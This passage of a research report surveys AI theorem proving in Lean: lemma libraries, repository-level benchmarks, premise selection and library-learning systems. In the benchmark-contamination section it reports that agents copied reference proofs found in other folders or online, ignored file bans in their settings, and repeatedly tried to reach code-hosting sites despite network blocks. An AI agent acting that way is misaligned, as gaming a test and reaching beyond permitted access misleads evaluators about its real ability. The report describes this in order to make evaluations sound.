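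That is about 770 times the length of the Fermat code. At 11 days for each 13 million lines, eight teams working in parallel would need about three years. Writing the code therefore seems feasible if somebody pays for it, but compiling it could be harder. The Fermat code takes five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine, so 770 times as much code would take about six months. Asher calls for new infrastructure, including builds shared across many machines.

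Avigad and colleagues, seven prominent members of the Lean community, also want nearly all of mathematics formalized. Alonso (2026) reports in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* that they think most of it could be formalized within three years, and that they want more resources for Tau Ceti and for Formal Frontier, where AI agents turn texts into formal libraries. But they oppose formalizing everything as fast as possible, and write that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all." They fear that it would waste millions of dollars, discourage good research and make a second attempt difficult.

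Both sides therefore want a shared public library that avoids duplication. They differ mainly in how urgently they think the library is needed and how much they worry about poor code. The unit distance figures support Asher's case for shared foundations. The Fermat and sphere-packing projects support his critics, because fast work on a single theorem left foundations that others couldn't easily use. Asher makes much the same criticism of one-off projects, so he wants a coordinated effort.

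This evidence does not fully support the claim that poor formalizations are worse than none. The sphere-packing team carried on with its own version, and Buzzard is continuing his formalization of a more modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so neither AI-written proof prevented better work. A proof that nobody reuses can still show that a result is correct. Avigad and colleagues accept that the Lean code showed OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result to be correct, though they call its prose proof mostly incomprehensible.

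Poor code does more damage once other work depends on it, as happened in the logic textbook project. This supports a principle in Alonso's summary that a library should set its standards at the start instead of accepting bad code and fixing it later. Poor code is less of a problem in standalone proofs that nobody intends to build on.

Falling costs weaken both arguments. Armstrong says that formalizing research went from possible to easy in six months. If that trend continues, a bad library will become cheaper to replace, so the damage it does is less likely to last. But waiting will also become more attractive, because the same money will buy a larger and probably better library a year later.

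## Choosing a test that shows whether the library helps

How much a library seems to help depends on the problems we test it with. Extra lemmas don't help if a prover can already solve a problem with school algebra and one tactic. But when a problem comes from the middle of a compiler proof, the prover may be unable to make progress without the project's earlier results.

### Competition problems

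The two best-known tests for provers use self-contained competition problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) describes miniF2F as 488 problems from high-school contests and PutnamBench as 672 problems from the Putnam, a contest for university students. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted everything a theorem depends on, either directly or through other definitions and lemmas. The average PutnamBench theorem depends on about three library items and nothing else. The average theorem in VeriSoftBench, which draws on software verification projects, depends on 49 items, 38 of which belong to the project.

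In *miniCTX*, Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) showed how much the choice of test can distort a result. They trained one small model in two ways. One version saw only the current goal, while the other also saw the earlier part of the file, with its definitions and lemmas. On miniF2F, which consists of competition problems, the two versions scored 32.8 and 33.6 percent. On theorems from real projects, they scored 19.5 and 35.9 percent. The miniF2F scores alone would suggest that the extra material barely helps.

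Competition problems have also become too easy. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proved all 672 PutnamBench problems at an average cost of $4.72. An agent using DeepSeek V4 also proved all of them, at an average cost of $0.17. A library might reduce these costs, but it can't increase the number of problems these systems prove.

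The number of attempts matters too. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, estimate it for each problem by making n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two correct attempts out of 32, pass@8 is 44 percent. They also measure refine@k, where the model makes up to k attempts in a row and sees Lean's error messages after each failure.

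Suppose a library raises the chance of success on each attempt from 2 to 20 percent, as in the earlier break-even example. With one attempt per problem, the score rises by 18 percentage points. With eight attempts, it rises by 68 points, from 15 to 83 percent. With 64, it rises by only 27 points, because the prover already solves 73 percent of the problems without the library. The same library can therefore look much more or less useful depending on k, the number of attempts per problem.

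### How researchers turn a project into a test

A repository-level benchmark takes its problems from real formal projects, and provers have to solve them with those projects' own definitions and lemmas. Researchers build one by choosing a theorem already proved in a project, restoring the project's files to a fixed version, and removing the proof. They then decide which parts of the project the prover may see.

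miniCTX contains 762 theorems from six sources, including a project on the prime number theorem, a physics library and recent additions to Mathlib. Each entry has the theorem's statement, the part of the file that comes before it, and the information needed to reconstruct the rest of the project. The material before a theorem averages 18,690 tokens, compared with 153 for miniF2F.

A prover's success rate depends heavily on what it is given. GPT-4o proved 9 percent of theorems from one file when given the definitions, 22 percent when also given the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34 percent with the proofs of those lemmas as well. Some of the benefit of a library may therefore come from imitating its proofs rather than citing its lemmas.

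*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduces RLM25, a benchmark of 619 theorems from six research projects that together use four versions of Lean. But it tests how well models translate statements into Lean, not how well they prove them, so it can't show whether a library makes proofs easier.

A test is contaminated when a model has already seen its proofs in training. Hu and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection, depending on whether only the proof is new to the model, the surrounding code is new too, or the whole project is new. For Mathlib, they chose theorems added since March 2024, which older models could not have seen. This protection expires as developers train new models. In 2026, Klingner and colleagues tested 14 models using 50 miniCTX problems. Judging by their names, these problems came mostly or entirely from Mathlib, and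 the newer models may well have seen them.

Researchers keep tests fresh in several ways. In *Live Lean Triathlon*, Cao, Qiu and colleagues present a benchmark that they keep updating. ProofBench, whose results Epoch AI tracks, has a private set of 100 problems. *Pythagoras-Prover* alters the 244 miniF2F test problems to produce 488 new ones.

An agent may also find the original proof during the test. Lwin caught agents submitting near-copies of reference proofs they had found in other folders or downloaded. Listing forbidden files in the agent's settings did not stop this, so Lwin used the operating system to restrict file access and blocked all network traffic except to the model provider. In one set of runs with these restrictions, agents still tried to reach public code-hosting sites 425 times, on 26 of 86 tasks.

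### VeriSoftBench

VeriSoftBench, released in February 2026, is the most detailed test of this kind for software verification. It has 500 theorems from 23 open-source Lean projects on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. Xin and colleagues left out theorems that a standard tactic could prove alone, and chose the rest to vary in proof length and number of dependencies.

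The researchers tested the models in two conditions. For curated context, they gave the model the definitions and lemmas from other files that the original proof used, plus any further definitions these required. For full-repository context, they gave it the definitions and lemma statements from the whole project. When a project was too long for the model to read, they included the needed items first and filled the remaining space with others. In both conditions, they hid the proofs of the lemmas and left out lemmas that came earlier in the theorem's own file.

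| Model | Curated context | Full repository |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Each model had eight attempts per theorem. The first three could also revise each failed attempt up to three times.

Irrelevant material lowered Gemini's score by about six points and Opus's by eight. But even with the right lemmas, Gemini failed on 59 percent of the theorems, so better premise selection alone would not have been enough. In about half of its failures, the first error was a name that Lean didn't recognize.

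Success also fell with depth, the length of the longest chain of definitions and lemmas behind a theorem:

| Depth | Gemini, curated context | Gemini, full repository |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 38.0% | 32.6% |
| 4–6 | 25.5% | 23.5% |
| 7 or more | 21.1% | 15.6% |

All three curated rates are below Gemini's overall 41 percent, so they can't be based on exactly the same results, and the trend is more reliable than the rates themselves. The correlation between depth and success was −0.36 with the full repository and −0.21 after the researchers adjusted for differences between projects. So depth matters within projects too, but it explains only a modest part of the difficulty.

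Both conditions always include the needed lemmas from other files, so neither withholds the library. A smaller comparison comes closer to withholding it. Harmonic's prover Aristotle needs a compiled project, so Xin and colleagues prepared 100 tasks in which provers could also use the earlier lemmas from the theorem's own file. Aristotle solved 69 percent and Gemini 65 percent. Without those lemmas, Gemini's score fell to 41 percent. This effect is large, but authors often write the lemmas just above a theorem specifically to prove it, so a general library would probably help less.

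### Whether the gap has closed

The table compares scores on competition and repository tests. The first two rows come from Hu and colleagues, and the second shows the small model they trained on file contents.

| Prover | Competition score | Repository score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% on miniF2F (2024) | 27% on miniCTX (2024) |
| Small model trained on file contents | 34% on miniF2F (2024) | 36% on miniCTX (2024) |
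| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 88% on miniF2F (2025) | 6% on VeriSoftBench (February 2026) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% on PutnamBench (October 2026) | 100% on the 100-task VeriSoftBench subset (October 2026) |

Frontier models have closed the gap on the 100-task subset. Even at its low effort setting and without special Lean tools, Opus 5 solved 99 of the tasks for a total of $101. In Lwin's tests, the other frontier models solved between 93 and 97 without such tools. However, these tests used the easier version of the benchmark, in which the same-file lemmas are available, and Lwin did not run all 500 tasks. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the proofs in training.

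AI provers still fail parts of harder tests. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) presents EasyProver, which solves nearly everything in the standard mathematics benchmarks but leaves almost half of a new set of code-verification statements unresolved. *Vero* (2026) tests agents on writing both the code and the proofs for 43 projects. The strongest agent satisfied more than 80 percent of the individual specifications but failed to build the reusable lemmas that the harder specifications needed.

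Some software tests don't reveal this problem. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports near-perfect scores on the correct parts of two benchmarks, CLEVER and Verina. But Verina's tasks depend on only about three project definitions each, so they are a weak test of how well a prover uses a large library.

There is much less evidence of progress for weaker provers. In Klingner and colleagues' tests, Goedel-Prover-V2-32B and another specialized model, Leanstral, were above average on miniF2F when they could revise their attempts. On miniCTX, with 32 independent attempts, the specialized models trailed every general-purpose model by more than 20 points. The comparison may be unfair to the Goedel models, because the researchers didn't use the prompt those models were designed for and one of the sampling settings apparently didn't work.

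Lean Eval, which Lean FRO says launched in June 2026, has harder problems. Most are known theorems that can be stated with Mathlib's definitions but are difficult to prove formally. In June, ByteDance's Seed Prover topped the leaderboard with 45 problems solved, and by November Axiom Prover had solved 264. Teams submit solutions without a common budget, so we can't tell how much any library contributed. According to *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the benchmark also isn't meant to measure whether the solutions are reusable.

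### A test of the strategy itself

Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremBench*, come closest to testing whether lemmas help weak provers. They took existing Lean proofs of classical theorems and made two versions of each problem. If the original proof of A used an earlier lemma B, the prover must prove A without being given B in the plain version, and can assume B in the other. Four small provers had 64 attempts at each version.

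| Prover | Without lemmas | With lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 5.3% | 26.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 3.5% | 3.5% |

These percentages fit a set of 57 theorems, which would mean DeepSeek's prover went from proving 3 to 15 and Kimina's from 3 to 4. The first gain is substantial, but the second could easily be chance. The results suggest that some weak provers can use the right lemmas, but the provers didn't have to find them among the thousands of unhelpful lemmas a real library would contain.

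A better test would give the same weaker prover the same problems and the same budget in three conditions:

1. The library is present, along with the usual search tools.
2. The library's lemmas are absent, but the definitions needed to state the problems remain.
3. Irrelevant lemmas of similar number and length replace the library's lemmas.

Suppose the prover solves 42 percent of the problems with the library, 30 percent without it, and 24 percent with irrelevant lemmas in its place. The library's net benefit is then 12 points. Irrelevant lemmas lower the prover's score by 6 points, and useful content raises it by 18 points compared with irrelevant content. Without the test on irrelevant lemmas, we couldn't tell whether a disappointing library had poor lemmas or too many for the prover to search.

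The budget should be set in money or computing time, not attempts, because reading a library uses both. At the prices in the earlier break-even example, $30 buys 60 attempts without the library and 50 with it.

The software that runs the model has to stay the same too. In Lwin's framework, GPT-5.6 Sol at low effort solved 100 of the VeriSoftBench tasks through one coding program, Codex, but only 70 through another, OpenCode. That difference is larger than the effect of the same-file lemmas on Gemini.

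The library's authors should finish it before anyone chooses the test problems, so that they can't tailor lemmas to those problems. Ideally the library would be newer than the prover's training data. A prover trained on Mathlib may remember its lemmas and reconstruct them when they are withheld, which would make the library look less useful than it is. Researchers should reject proofs that cite a withheld lemma, and check that the library's own lemmas have complete proofs. Lwin found six VeriSoftBench tasks where a proof could rely on unfinished lemmas from the project.

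The test needs hundreds of problems. Suppose that out of 500, the prover solves 60 only with the library and 25 only without it. The net gain is 35 problems, or 7 percentage points. If the library made no difference, those 85 problems would split about evenly, and the two counts would typically differ by about √85, or 9. A gain of 35 would therefore be very unlikely to be due to chance.

No existing benchmark includes all three conditions, but several could be adapted:

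| Benchmark | What it offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| miniCTX | Theorems with and without the surrounding project | Irrelevant lemmas, and problems that newer models have not seen |
| VeriSoftBench | 500 tasks with a record of the lemmas each proof used | A condition without the library and one with only irrelevant lemmas |
| TheoremBench | The same small provers with and without lemmas | Irrelevant lemmas, and a library to search |
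| Lean Eval | Hard problems, with optional outside libraries | A fixed prover and budget, and easier problems |

Lean Eval's rules let solutions import Lean Pool and Axiom's libraries for the Stacks Project and the classification of finite simple groups, but problem statements may not use them. Researchers could therefore include or exclude a whole library without changing the problem. Currently, importing Axiom's two libraries fails because they use versions of Lean or Mathlib that don't match the benchmark's. Most of the problems are also probably too hard for a weaker prover, even with a good library.

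VeriSoftBench would need the fewest changes. Its records show which lemmas to remove, and its projects contain plenty of others to replace them. The replacements should come from an unrelated subject, because a lemma that the original proof didn't use can still help a prover find a proof. Xin and colleagues give the example of a theorem about 32-bit numbers whose original proof didn't need the 64-bit version, although seeing that version could show a model how to prove the theorem.

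AutoformBench could test the whole strategy, including building the library. Arnal and colleagues drew its problems from only 24 sources, so many of the problems share a subject. A strong model could build a library while solving some of the problems from a source, and a weaker prover could then attempt the rest with and without that library.

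## Giving a weaker prover access to the library

We can give a weaker prover access to a library by putting lemmas in its prompt when it needs them, or by training it on proofs that use the library. Putting lemmas in the prompt works even if the library was finished after the prover was trained, but the lemmas take up space and we need a way to choose them. A prover trained on the library doesn't need to search for lemmas, and it learns how people use them as well as what they state, but it won't have learned any lemmas added after training.

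Training a small prover can take fairly little computing power. For *REAL-Prover*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters in about 18 hours on eight graphics processors, using some 210,000 examples of single proof steps. They also combined the two routes by including retrieved lemmas in the training examples, which trained the model to use them.

### How premise selection works

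Most current systems for Lean follow ReProver, the prover that came with the LeanDojo toolkit in 2023. It turned goals and lemmas into vectors (lists of numbers) and looked for lemmas whose vectors were close to the goal's. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSearch v2*, describe a fuller version of the process:

1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns every lemma in the library into a vector in advance. When the prover has a goal, the same model turns the goal, or a description of it, into a vector too.
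2. **Rank.** The system sorts the lemmas by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the goal's, and keeps the top 50.
3. **Re-rank.** A slower model reads the goal next to each of the 50 lemmas and estimates how likely each one is to be relevant.
4. **Insert.** The system puts the names and statements of the best lemmas into the prompt.
5. **Prove.** The prover writes a proof, and Lean checks it.
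6. **Retry.** If the proof fails, the system uses the failed attempt and Lean's error message to search again.

One of Shen and colleagues' prompts shows what the prover has to do with the result. The goal concerns the real parts of complex numbers, and the retrieved lemmas include `Complex.add_re`, which says that the real part of z + w is the real part of z plus the real part of w. This proof uses it:

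```lean
example (A B C D : ℂ) (h : B + D = A + C) :
    B.re + D.re = A.re + C.re := by
  rw [← Complex.add_re, ← Complex.add_re, h]
```

The system has to find the lemma among hundreds of thousands. The prover then has to recognize that this lemma applies and that another one in the prompt, about regrouping sums, doesn't help here. Finally, it has to use the lemma backwards, because the lemma splits the real part of a sum in two and this proof needs to join two real parts. The arrows reverse the lemma, and without them Lean reports an error.

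An embedding model learns from existing proofs by moving each goal's vector towards those of the lemmas its proof used and away from those of other lemmas. Zhu and colleagues, who built the selector for LeanHammer, retrained ReProver on their own data. ReProver's top 32 suggestions contained 39 percent of the lemmas a proof needed, while their selector's top 32 contained 73 percent with a model less than half the size. One likely reason is that ReProver learned to predict lemmas for the next step, and their selector for the whole proof. Even their smallest version, with 23 million parameters, found 68 percent, so good lemma selection doesn't require a large model.

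People and AI agents can also use search engines for lemmas. Loogle searches by the form of an expression, while LeanSearch, LeanExplore and Lean Finder accept ordinary language. In Gao and colleagues' tests, LeanSearch put the right result first for 34 percent of queries without re-ranking and 47 percent with it.

Searching for lemmas similar to the goal can miss ones the proof needs. Gao and colleagues give the example of a short Lean proof that (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) can't be factored over the integers when p is prime. It uses three lemmas from distant parts of Mathlib, two of them about cyclotomic polynomials, which don't appear in the problem statement. LeanSearch v2 therefore has a reasoning mode, in which a strong model sketches a proof and searches for each step. If the library doesn't support the sketch, the model revises it up to three times. This costs about $1.10 per theorem, over six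 times the DeepSeek agent's average cost per PutnamBench problem, so with a cheap prover, planning the search could easily cost more than the proving.

*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (Xu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the library's dependency graph instead. Its system starts with declarations that resemble the query and passes some of their relevance to the lemmas they depend on. A lemma can then rank highly because theorems similar to the goal rely on it, even if the lemma shares no words with the goal.

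### Added context compared with training

Nabi, Vogl and Nabi (2026), in *When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?*, compared the effects of added context and Lean training. They tested five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, the general-purpose models Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B (with 8 and 32 billion parameters), and the Lean provers Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, which other researchers had made by training those two Qwen3 models on Lean proofs.

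Each model tried all 488 miniF2F problems with four kinds of context:

- **None.** The model saw only the problem.
- **Knowledge graph.** The model also saw entries from a graph of 364 basic theorems and definitions with 9,434 links, such as "generalizes" or "is analogous to". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had proposed the links after considering every ordered pair of entries.
- **Mathlib search.** The model suggested beginnings of names, such as `Nat.Prime`, and a program looked up theorems and definitions whose names matched.
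- **Both.** The model saw the results of both searches.

A model had up to 32 attempts at each problem, and each new attempt was a correction of the previous one. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Model | None | Knowledge graph | Mathlib search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62 | 48 | 62 | 46 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 205 | 219 | 204 | 205 |
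| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 237 | 234 | 235 | 208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 365 | 358 | 359 | 366 |

Lean training raised the solve rate by 33 to 38 percentage points, whatever the context. No added context raised any model's rate by more than 3 points. The smaller Goedel model solved more than three times as many problems as Qwen3-32B, which is four times its size.

With the knowledge graph, the smaller Goedel model solved 14 more problems and Qwen3-32B solved 14 fewer. The loss is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007), but the gain is less certain (p = 0.029), because Nabi and colleagues made 20 such comparisons and we would expect about one of them to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. The graph's effects on the other three models could easily be due to chance, as could all the effects of the Mathlib search. The larger Goedel model did poorly with both kinds of context partly because 28 of the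 prompts were too long for it and counted as failures.

Different contexts helped with different problems. With the best context for each problem, the models would solve between 6 percent (Sonnet) and 58 percent (Qwen3-8B) more problems than with no context. These gains come with four times as many attempts, but the smaller models keep most of the gain when each context gets only eight attempts. The smaller Goedel model still solves 27 more problems, and Sonnet solves five more. But four runs of eight attempts also give a model four fresh starts, while a single run of 32 keeps correcting one proof, so fresh starts without any context might produce some of the same gain. Nobody has yet shown how to pick the best context in advance.

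The comparison leaves open whether a library helps weaker provers. Lean training teaches syntax, tactics and proof strategy as well as lemmas, so the 33 to 38 points don't measure library knowledge alone. The Mathlib search matched only the beginnings of names, so the model had to know roughly what a lemma was called to find it. `Nat.Prime` matches 110 declarations, and the program ranked its matches without comparing their statements with the goal. The added context appeared only in the first prompt, so after a failed attempt the prover had to continue from its own code and Lean's error messages.

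The choice of problems matters just as much, because competition problems need few library lemmas and the models probably already knew most of the basic theorems in the graph. Nabi and colleagues also gave all five models the same generic prompt and switched off the open models' step-by-step reasoning. The larger Goedel model solved 49 percent of the problems, far below the 88 percent it scored on miniF2F in 2025. The study is good evidence that crude context doesn't replace training, but it is weak evidence about whether good lemma search helps on problems that need a library.

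### Better search and problems that need lemmas

*DAPS* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) kept the competition problems but used a selector trained on Mathlib's dependencies. With four attempts per problem, the selector raised the smaller Goedel model's score on the miniF2F test set from 49.9 to 54.0 percent, and DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B's from 48.2 to 49.1 percent. Neither prover had been trained with lists of lemmas, and such training might increase the gains. Still, a much better search improved results only modestly on problems of this kind.

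Shen and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter prover in two versions, with and without retrieved lemmas. On FATE-M, a set of 141 algebra problems from university textbooks, the version with lemmas solved 56.7 percent and the version without them solved 44.7 percent. On ProofNet, which covers a wider range of undergraduate mathematics, the scores were 23.7 and 22.6 percent, a difference of about two problems. Retrieved lemmas therefore don't always help much on university-level problems. When the prover could solve a problem either way, the lemmas sometimes made the proof much shorter, in one case replacing six lines with a single citation.

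Xu and colleagues gave a strong model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 32 rounds on three sets of problems, with no search or with one of four versions of lemma search.

| Problems | No search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| FATE-H, 100 advanced algebra problems | 47 | 70–75 |
| 50 theorems recently added to Mathlib | 23 | 39–41 |
| 60 olympiad problems | 24 | 27–31 |

Search helped far more on algebra and Mathlib theorems than on olympiad problems. The simpler versions of search cut the total cost for the Mathlib theorems by about a fifth, presumably because the model needed fewer rounds, but raised it by 40 to 88 percent for the olympiad problems. A team whose proofs rarely need the library therefore probably shouldn't search it every time.

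### Whether weaker models gain more

Gao and colleagues tested LeanSearch v2's reasoning mode on FATE-H with two provers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the weaker Kimi K2. Xu and colleagues tested the same mode with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each prover solved within eight rounds.

| Prover | No search | With search | Extra problems | Share of previously unsolved problems |
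|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 | 12 | 11 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35 | 52 | 17 | 26% |

The weakest prover had the largest relative gain, solving 12 times as many problems as before, compared with about 1.5 times as many for Gemini. But the stronger provers solved more additional problems, and a larger share of those they had previously failed. The relative gain affects the cost of each proof, while how much work we can hand over to the weaker model depends on the number of extra problems it solves.

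The two teams' procedures differed in details, so small differences between the Gemini row and the others mean little. Sonnet wrote Kimi's search queries and the proof sketch in Kimi's prompt, so some of Kimi's gain may come from Sonnet's ideas rather than from the library. Kimi solved eight problems without the sketch in the simpler search mode.

A prover's size doesn't reliably predict how much it benefits from access to a library. In Nabi and colleagues' study, the knowledge graph helped the smaller model in each pair more, but the weakest model overall solved only two more problems with it. Chen and colleagues' selector helped one small prover much more than another of nearly the same size. In TheoremBench, the right lemmas likewise helped DeepSeek's prover far more than Kimina's.

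Nabi and colleagues also cite two 2026 papers by Khalov, Ataeva and Tuchkova, who gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B hints from a graph of Mathlib's dependencies. The hints helped mainly on problems that the prover rarely solved without them. Overall, lemmas seem to help most when a prover doesn't know them but is skilled enough to use them. A very weak prover may lack that skill, which is a reason to train it in Lean before giving it a library.

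### Where weaker provers fail

Finding the lemmas is often the first obstacle. Gao and colleagues took 69 theorems recently added to Mathlib and had experts list the key lemmas for each, including those for alternative proofs. For 30 percent of the theorems, LeanSearch v2's first ten results contained every key lemma for at least one proof. The share rose to 44 percent with 50 results. ReProver reached 4 percent with 50 results, but it was designed to help with the next step of a proof rather than to plan a whole one.

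Selectors also miss rare lemmas more often than common ones. In one test on Mathlib by Chen and colleagues, their selector's top 32 results included the most commonly needed lemmas 92 percent of the time and the rarest only 50 percent. The specialized lemmas that make a new library worth building are likely to be rare.

Provers also fail when they are given the lemmas. The provers in TheoremBench didn't have to search for lemmas, so search problems can't explain Kimina's small gain. Kimina may have failed to identify how the lemmas could help or to adapt them to the goal, or the rest of the proof may have been too hard. Irrelevant suggestions can also do harm. The smaller Goedel model did slightly worse with lemmas chosen by Zhu and colleagues' selector than with none, while DeepSeek's prover did slightly better.

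None of these experiments separates failing to recognize a useful lemma from failing to apply it. Researchers could start by checking which failed proofs cite the needed lemma. If the prover never mentions it, recognition is probably the problem, and a clearer description of the lemma might help. If the prover cites it and Lean rejects the step, the prover needs training in applying lemmas, or a tactic that applies them automatically. Hammers already do some of this by searching for ways to combine the lemmas they are given.

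### When the library has changed since training

A prover that relies on memory will cite lemmas by names that Mathlib has since changed, and it will miss newer lemmas. Lean rejects the outdated names, so using them wastes attempts but doesn't produce false theorems. Nabi and colleagues' system reduced the waste by listing the names Lean hadn't recognized and telling the model not to use them again.

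Search engines go out of date too. Of the 946 queries in Gao and colleagues' full test, 136 were for something missing from at least one of three engines' copies of Mathlib. Lean Finder's top ten results included the right answer for 70 percent of queries when these were left out, and 60 percent when they were included. An engine's index can also be newer than a project's version of Mathlib, so that it returns lemmas the project doesn't have.

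Updating an index is much easier than retraining a prover. LeanSearch v2 uses general-purpose models with no special training on Mathlib, and a single processor can embed the whole library in about six hours. Zhu and colleagues' selector updates its index at every call. Lean sends it the lemmas available at that point in the user's file, including the user's own, and it embeds only the ones it hasn't already processed. This usually takes about a second. The selector also helps with libraries it didn't train on, as the earlier results from six projects outside Mathlib show.

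Some evidence suggests that search also helps with mathematics newer than the prover. The theorems in Gao and colleagues' Mathlib set were added to the library more than six months after Sonnet 4.5's training data ended. Sonnet proved 2 of the 50 without search and 7 with it. A team with a new library can therefore start with search, and train its prover on the library once the names and statements stop changing.

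## Having a strong model prove lemmas that weaker models reuse

Most of the search experiments above used Mathlib, which people wrote. If AI models write the library instead, their lemmas have to help with problems other than the ones that prompted them. An early system that tried this appeared to succeed, but other researchers then found that it rarely used a lemma twice.

### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

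*LEGO-Prover* (2023) presents a system that builds a library of lemmas while it works through the miniF2F competition problems in Isabelle. The system has two parts, a prover and an evolver, and both use ChatGPT. The prover breaks an ordinary-language proof into steps, suggests lemmas that might help, retrieves similar ones from the library, and writes the formal proof. The evolver tries to prove the suggested lemmas and to generalize those already in the library.

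The library grew to 22,532 lemmas. With human-written proofs to work from, the system solved 55.3 percent of the validation problems and 50.0 percent of the test problems, compared with previous bests of 48.0 and 45.5 percent. In a shorter run on the validation problems, it solved 50.4 percent with the library and 47.1 percent without it, a difference of about eight problems.

The system's own paper reports that 24 percent of its 135 validation proofs drew on a retrieved lemma, and about half of those copied it directly. But a lemma is reused only if it helps with more than one problem. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) searched the released logs for lemmas that appeared in at least two solutions. Only 1,233 lemmas, about 6 percent of the library, reached the final proving step of a solved problem. One of them appeared word for word in two solutions, and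 none appeared in three. They also searched for the lemmas' names, in case the prover had changed the spacing or a comment, and found six names that appeared in two solutions.

They then gave each problem its own library, so that no lemma could pass from one problem to another. On 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original. The sample is tiny, and a library shared by only 12 problems has little chance to help, but the result is consistent with the logs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues think the system gained mainly from retrying lemmas that had failed.

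A prover might also adapt an old lemma instead of copying it. To test this, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, measured what share of a lemma's words they would have to delete or replace for it to appear in a proof, allowing any number of extra words in between. If 18 of a lemma's 20 words appear in the proof in the same order, the share is 10 percent.

Some resemblance is inevitable when one model writes all the lemmas and proofs. The researchers therefore compared the retrieved lemmas with library lemmas the prover had not seen. The retrieved lemmas were more likely than the unseen ones to closely resemble one proof, so the prover was using them. But they were no more likely to resemble two proofs.

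### Equal attempts and equal cost

The 2025 study also compared LEGO-Prover with Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler method in which a model translates the proof into Isabelle and automatic tools fill the gaps. A LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much with GPT-4o and 14 times as much with o3-mini, largely because the evolver runs alongside the prover. The table shows the share of problems each system solved when both had the same number of attempts and when both had the same budget.

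| Model and problems | Draft-Sketch-Prove | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, whole test set | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o, a fifth of the test set | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini, a tenth of the test set | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

LEGO-Prover's lead with GPT-4o and o3-mini disappears at equal cost, and it had no lead with GPT-4o-mini even before adjusting for cost. The o3-mini figures come from only about 24 problems, so they are much less reliable than those for GPT-4o-mini.

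These results are strong evidence against LEGO-Prover's library but weaker evidence against libraries in general. Competition problems share few lemmas, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect the models of the time couldn't reliably write general lemmas. They suggest such systems might do better with libraries written by people.

### Keeping only the lemmas that several problems need

LEGO-Prover kept almost any lemma that Isabelle accepted, unless it was nearly identical to an existing one. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DreamProver*, were much more selective. Their system works on one subject at a time, such as inequalities. It tries to prove up to 100 training theorems in Lean, splits the hard ones into smaller theorems, and then revises its library:

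1. It describes the smaller theorems in ordinary language and groups similar ones.
2. It asks the model for general lemmas that would help with each group.
3. It removes near-duplicates and, when the library is full, the lemmas it has used least.
4. It adds a new lemma only if the model can prove it.

After five rounds, the library holds fewer than 100 lemmas, so all of it fits in the prompt and the prover doesn't need a search engine. One of the lemmas is Nesbitt's inequality, which says that for positive a, b and c,

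a/(b + c) + b/(c + a) + c/(a + b) ≥ 3/2

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the system with GPT-5.3-Codex on 154 inequality problems outside the training set.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One round of revision | 76 |
| One round, without grouping similar theorems | 53 |
| One round, with LEGO-Prover's style of retrieval | 61 |
| No library | 55 |

The same model therefore solved 49 more problems when given a selective library, but no more when given an unselective one. In the full system, 35 of the 41 inequality lemmas helped with at least one test problem, and the prover used them 93 times in total. Reuse was less common in combinatorics, where 19 lemmas were used 23 times in total.

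Zhang and colleagues didn't give the versions with and without a library the same budget, so part of the gain could come from extra computation. They report how much text the model wrote, both for DreamProver and for Hilbert, an earlier system that doesn't carry lemmas from one problem to the next. From these figures we can calculate a break-even point, like the one for building a library. In combinatorics, DreamProver would have to run on about 85 problems to save as much text, compared with Hilbert, as it took to build the library. The test had only 43 problems, so DreamProver wrote more in total, although it solved 26 of them and Hilbert solved 17. For inequalities, the break-even point was about 130 problems and the test had 154, so DreamProver wrote less in total.

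### Turning solved tasks into a library

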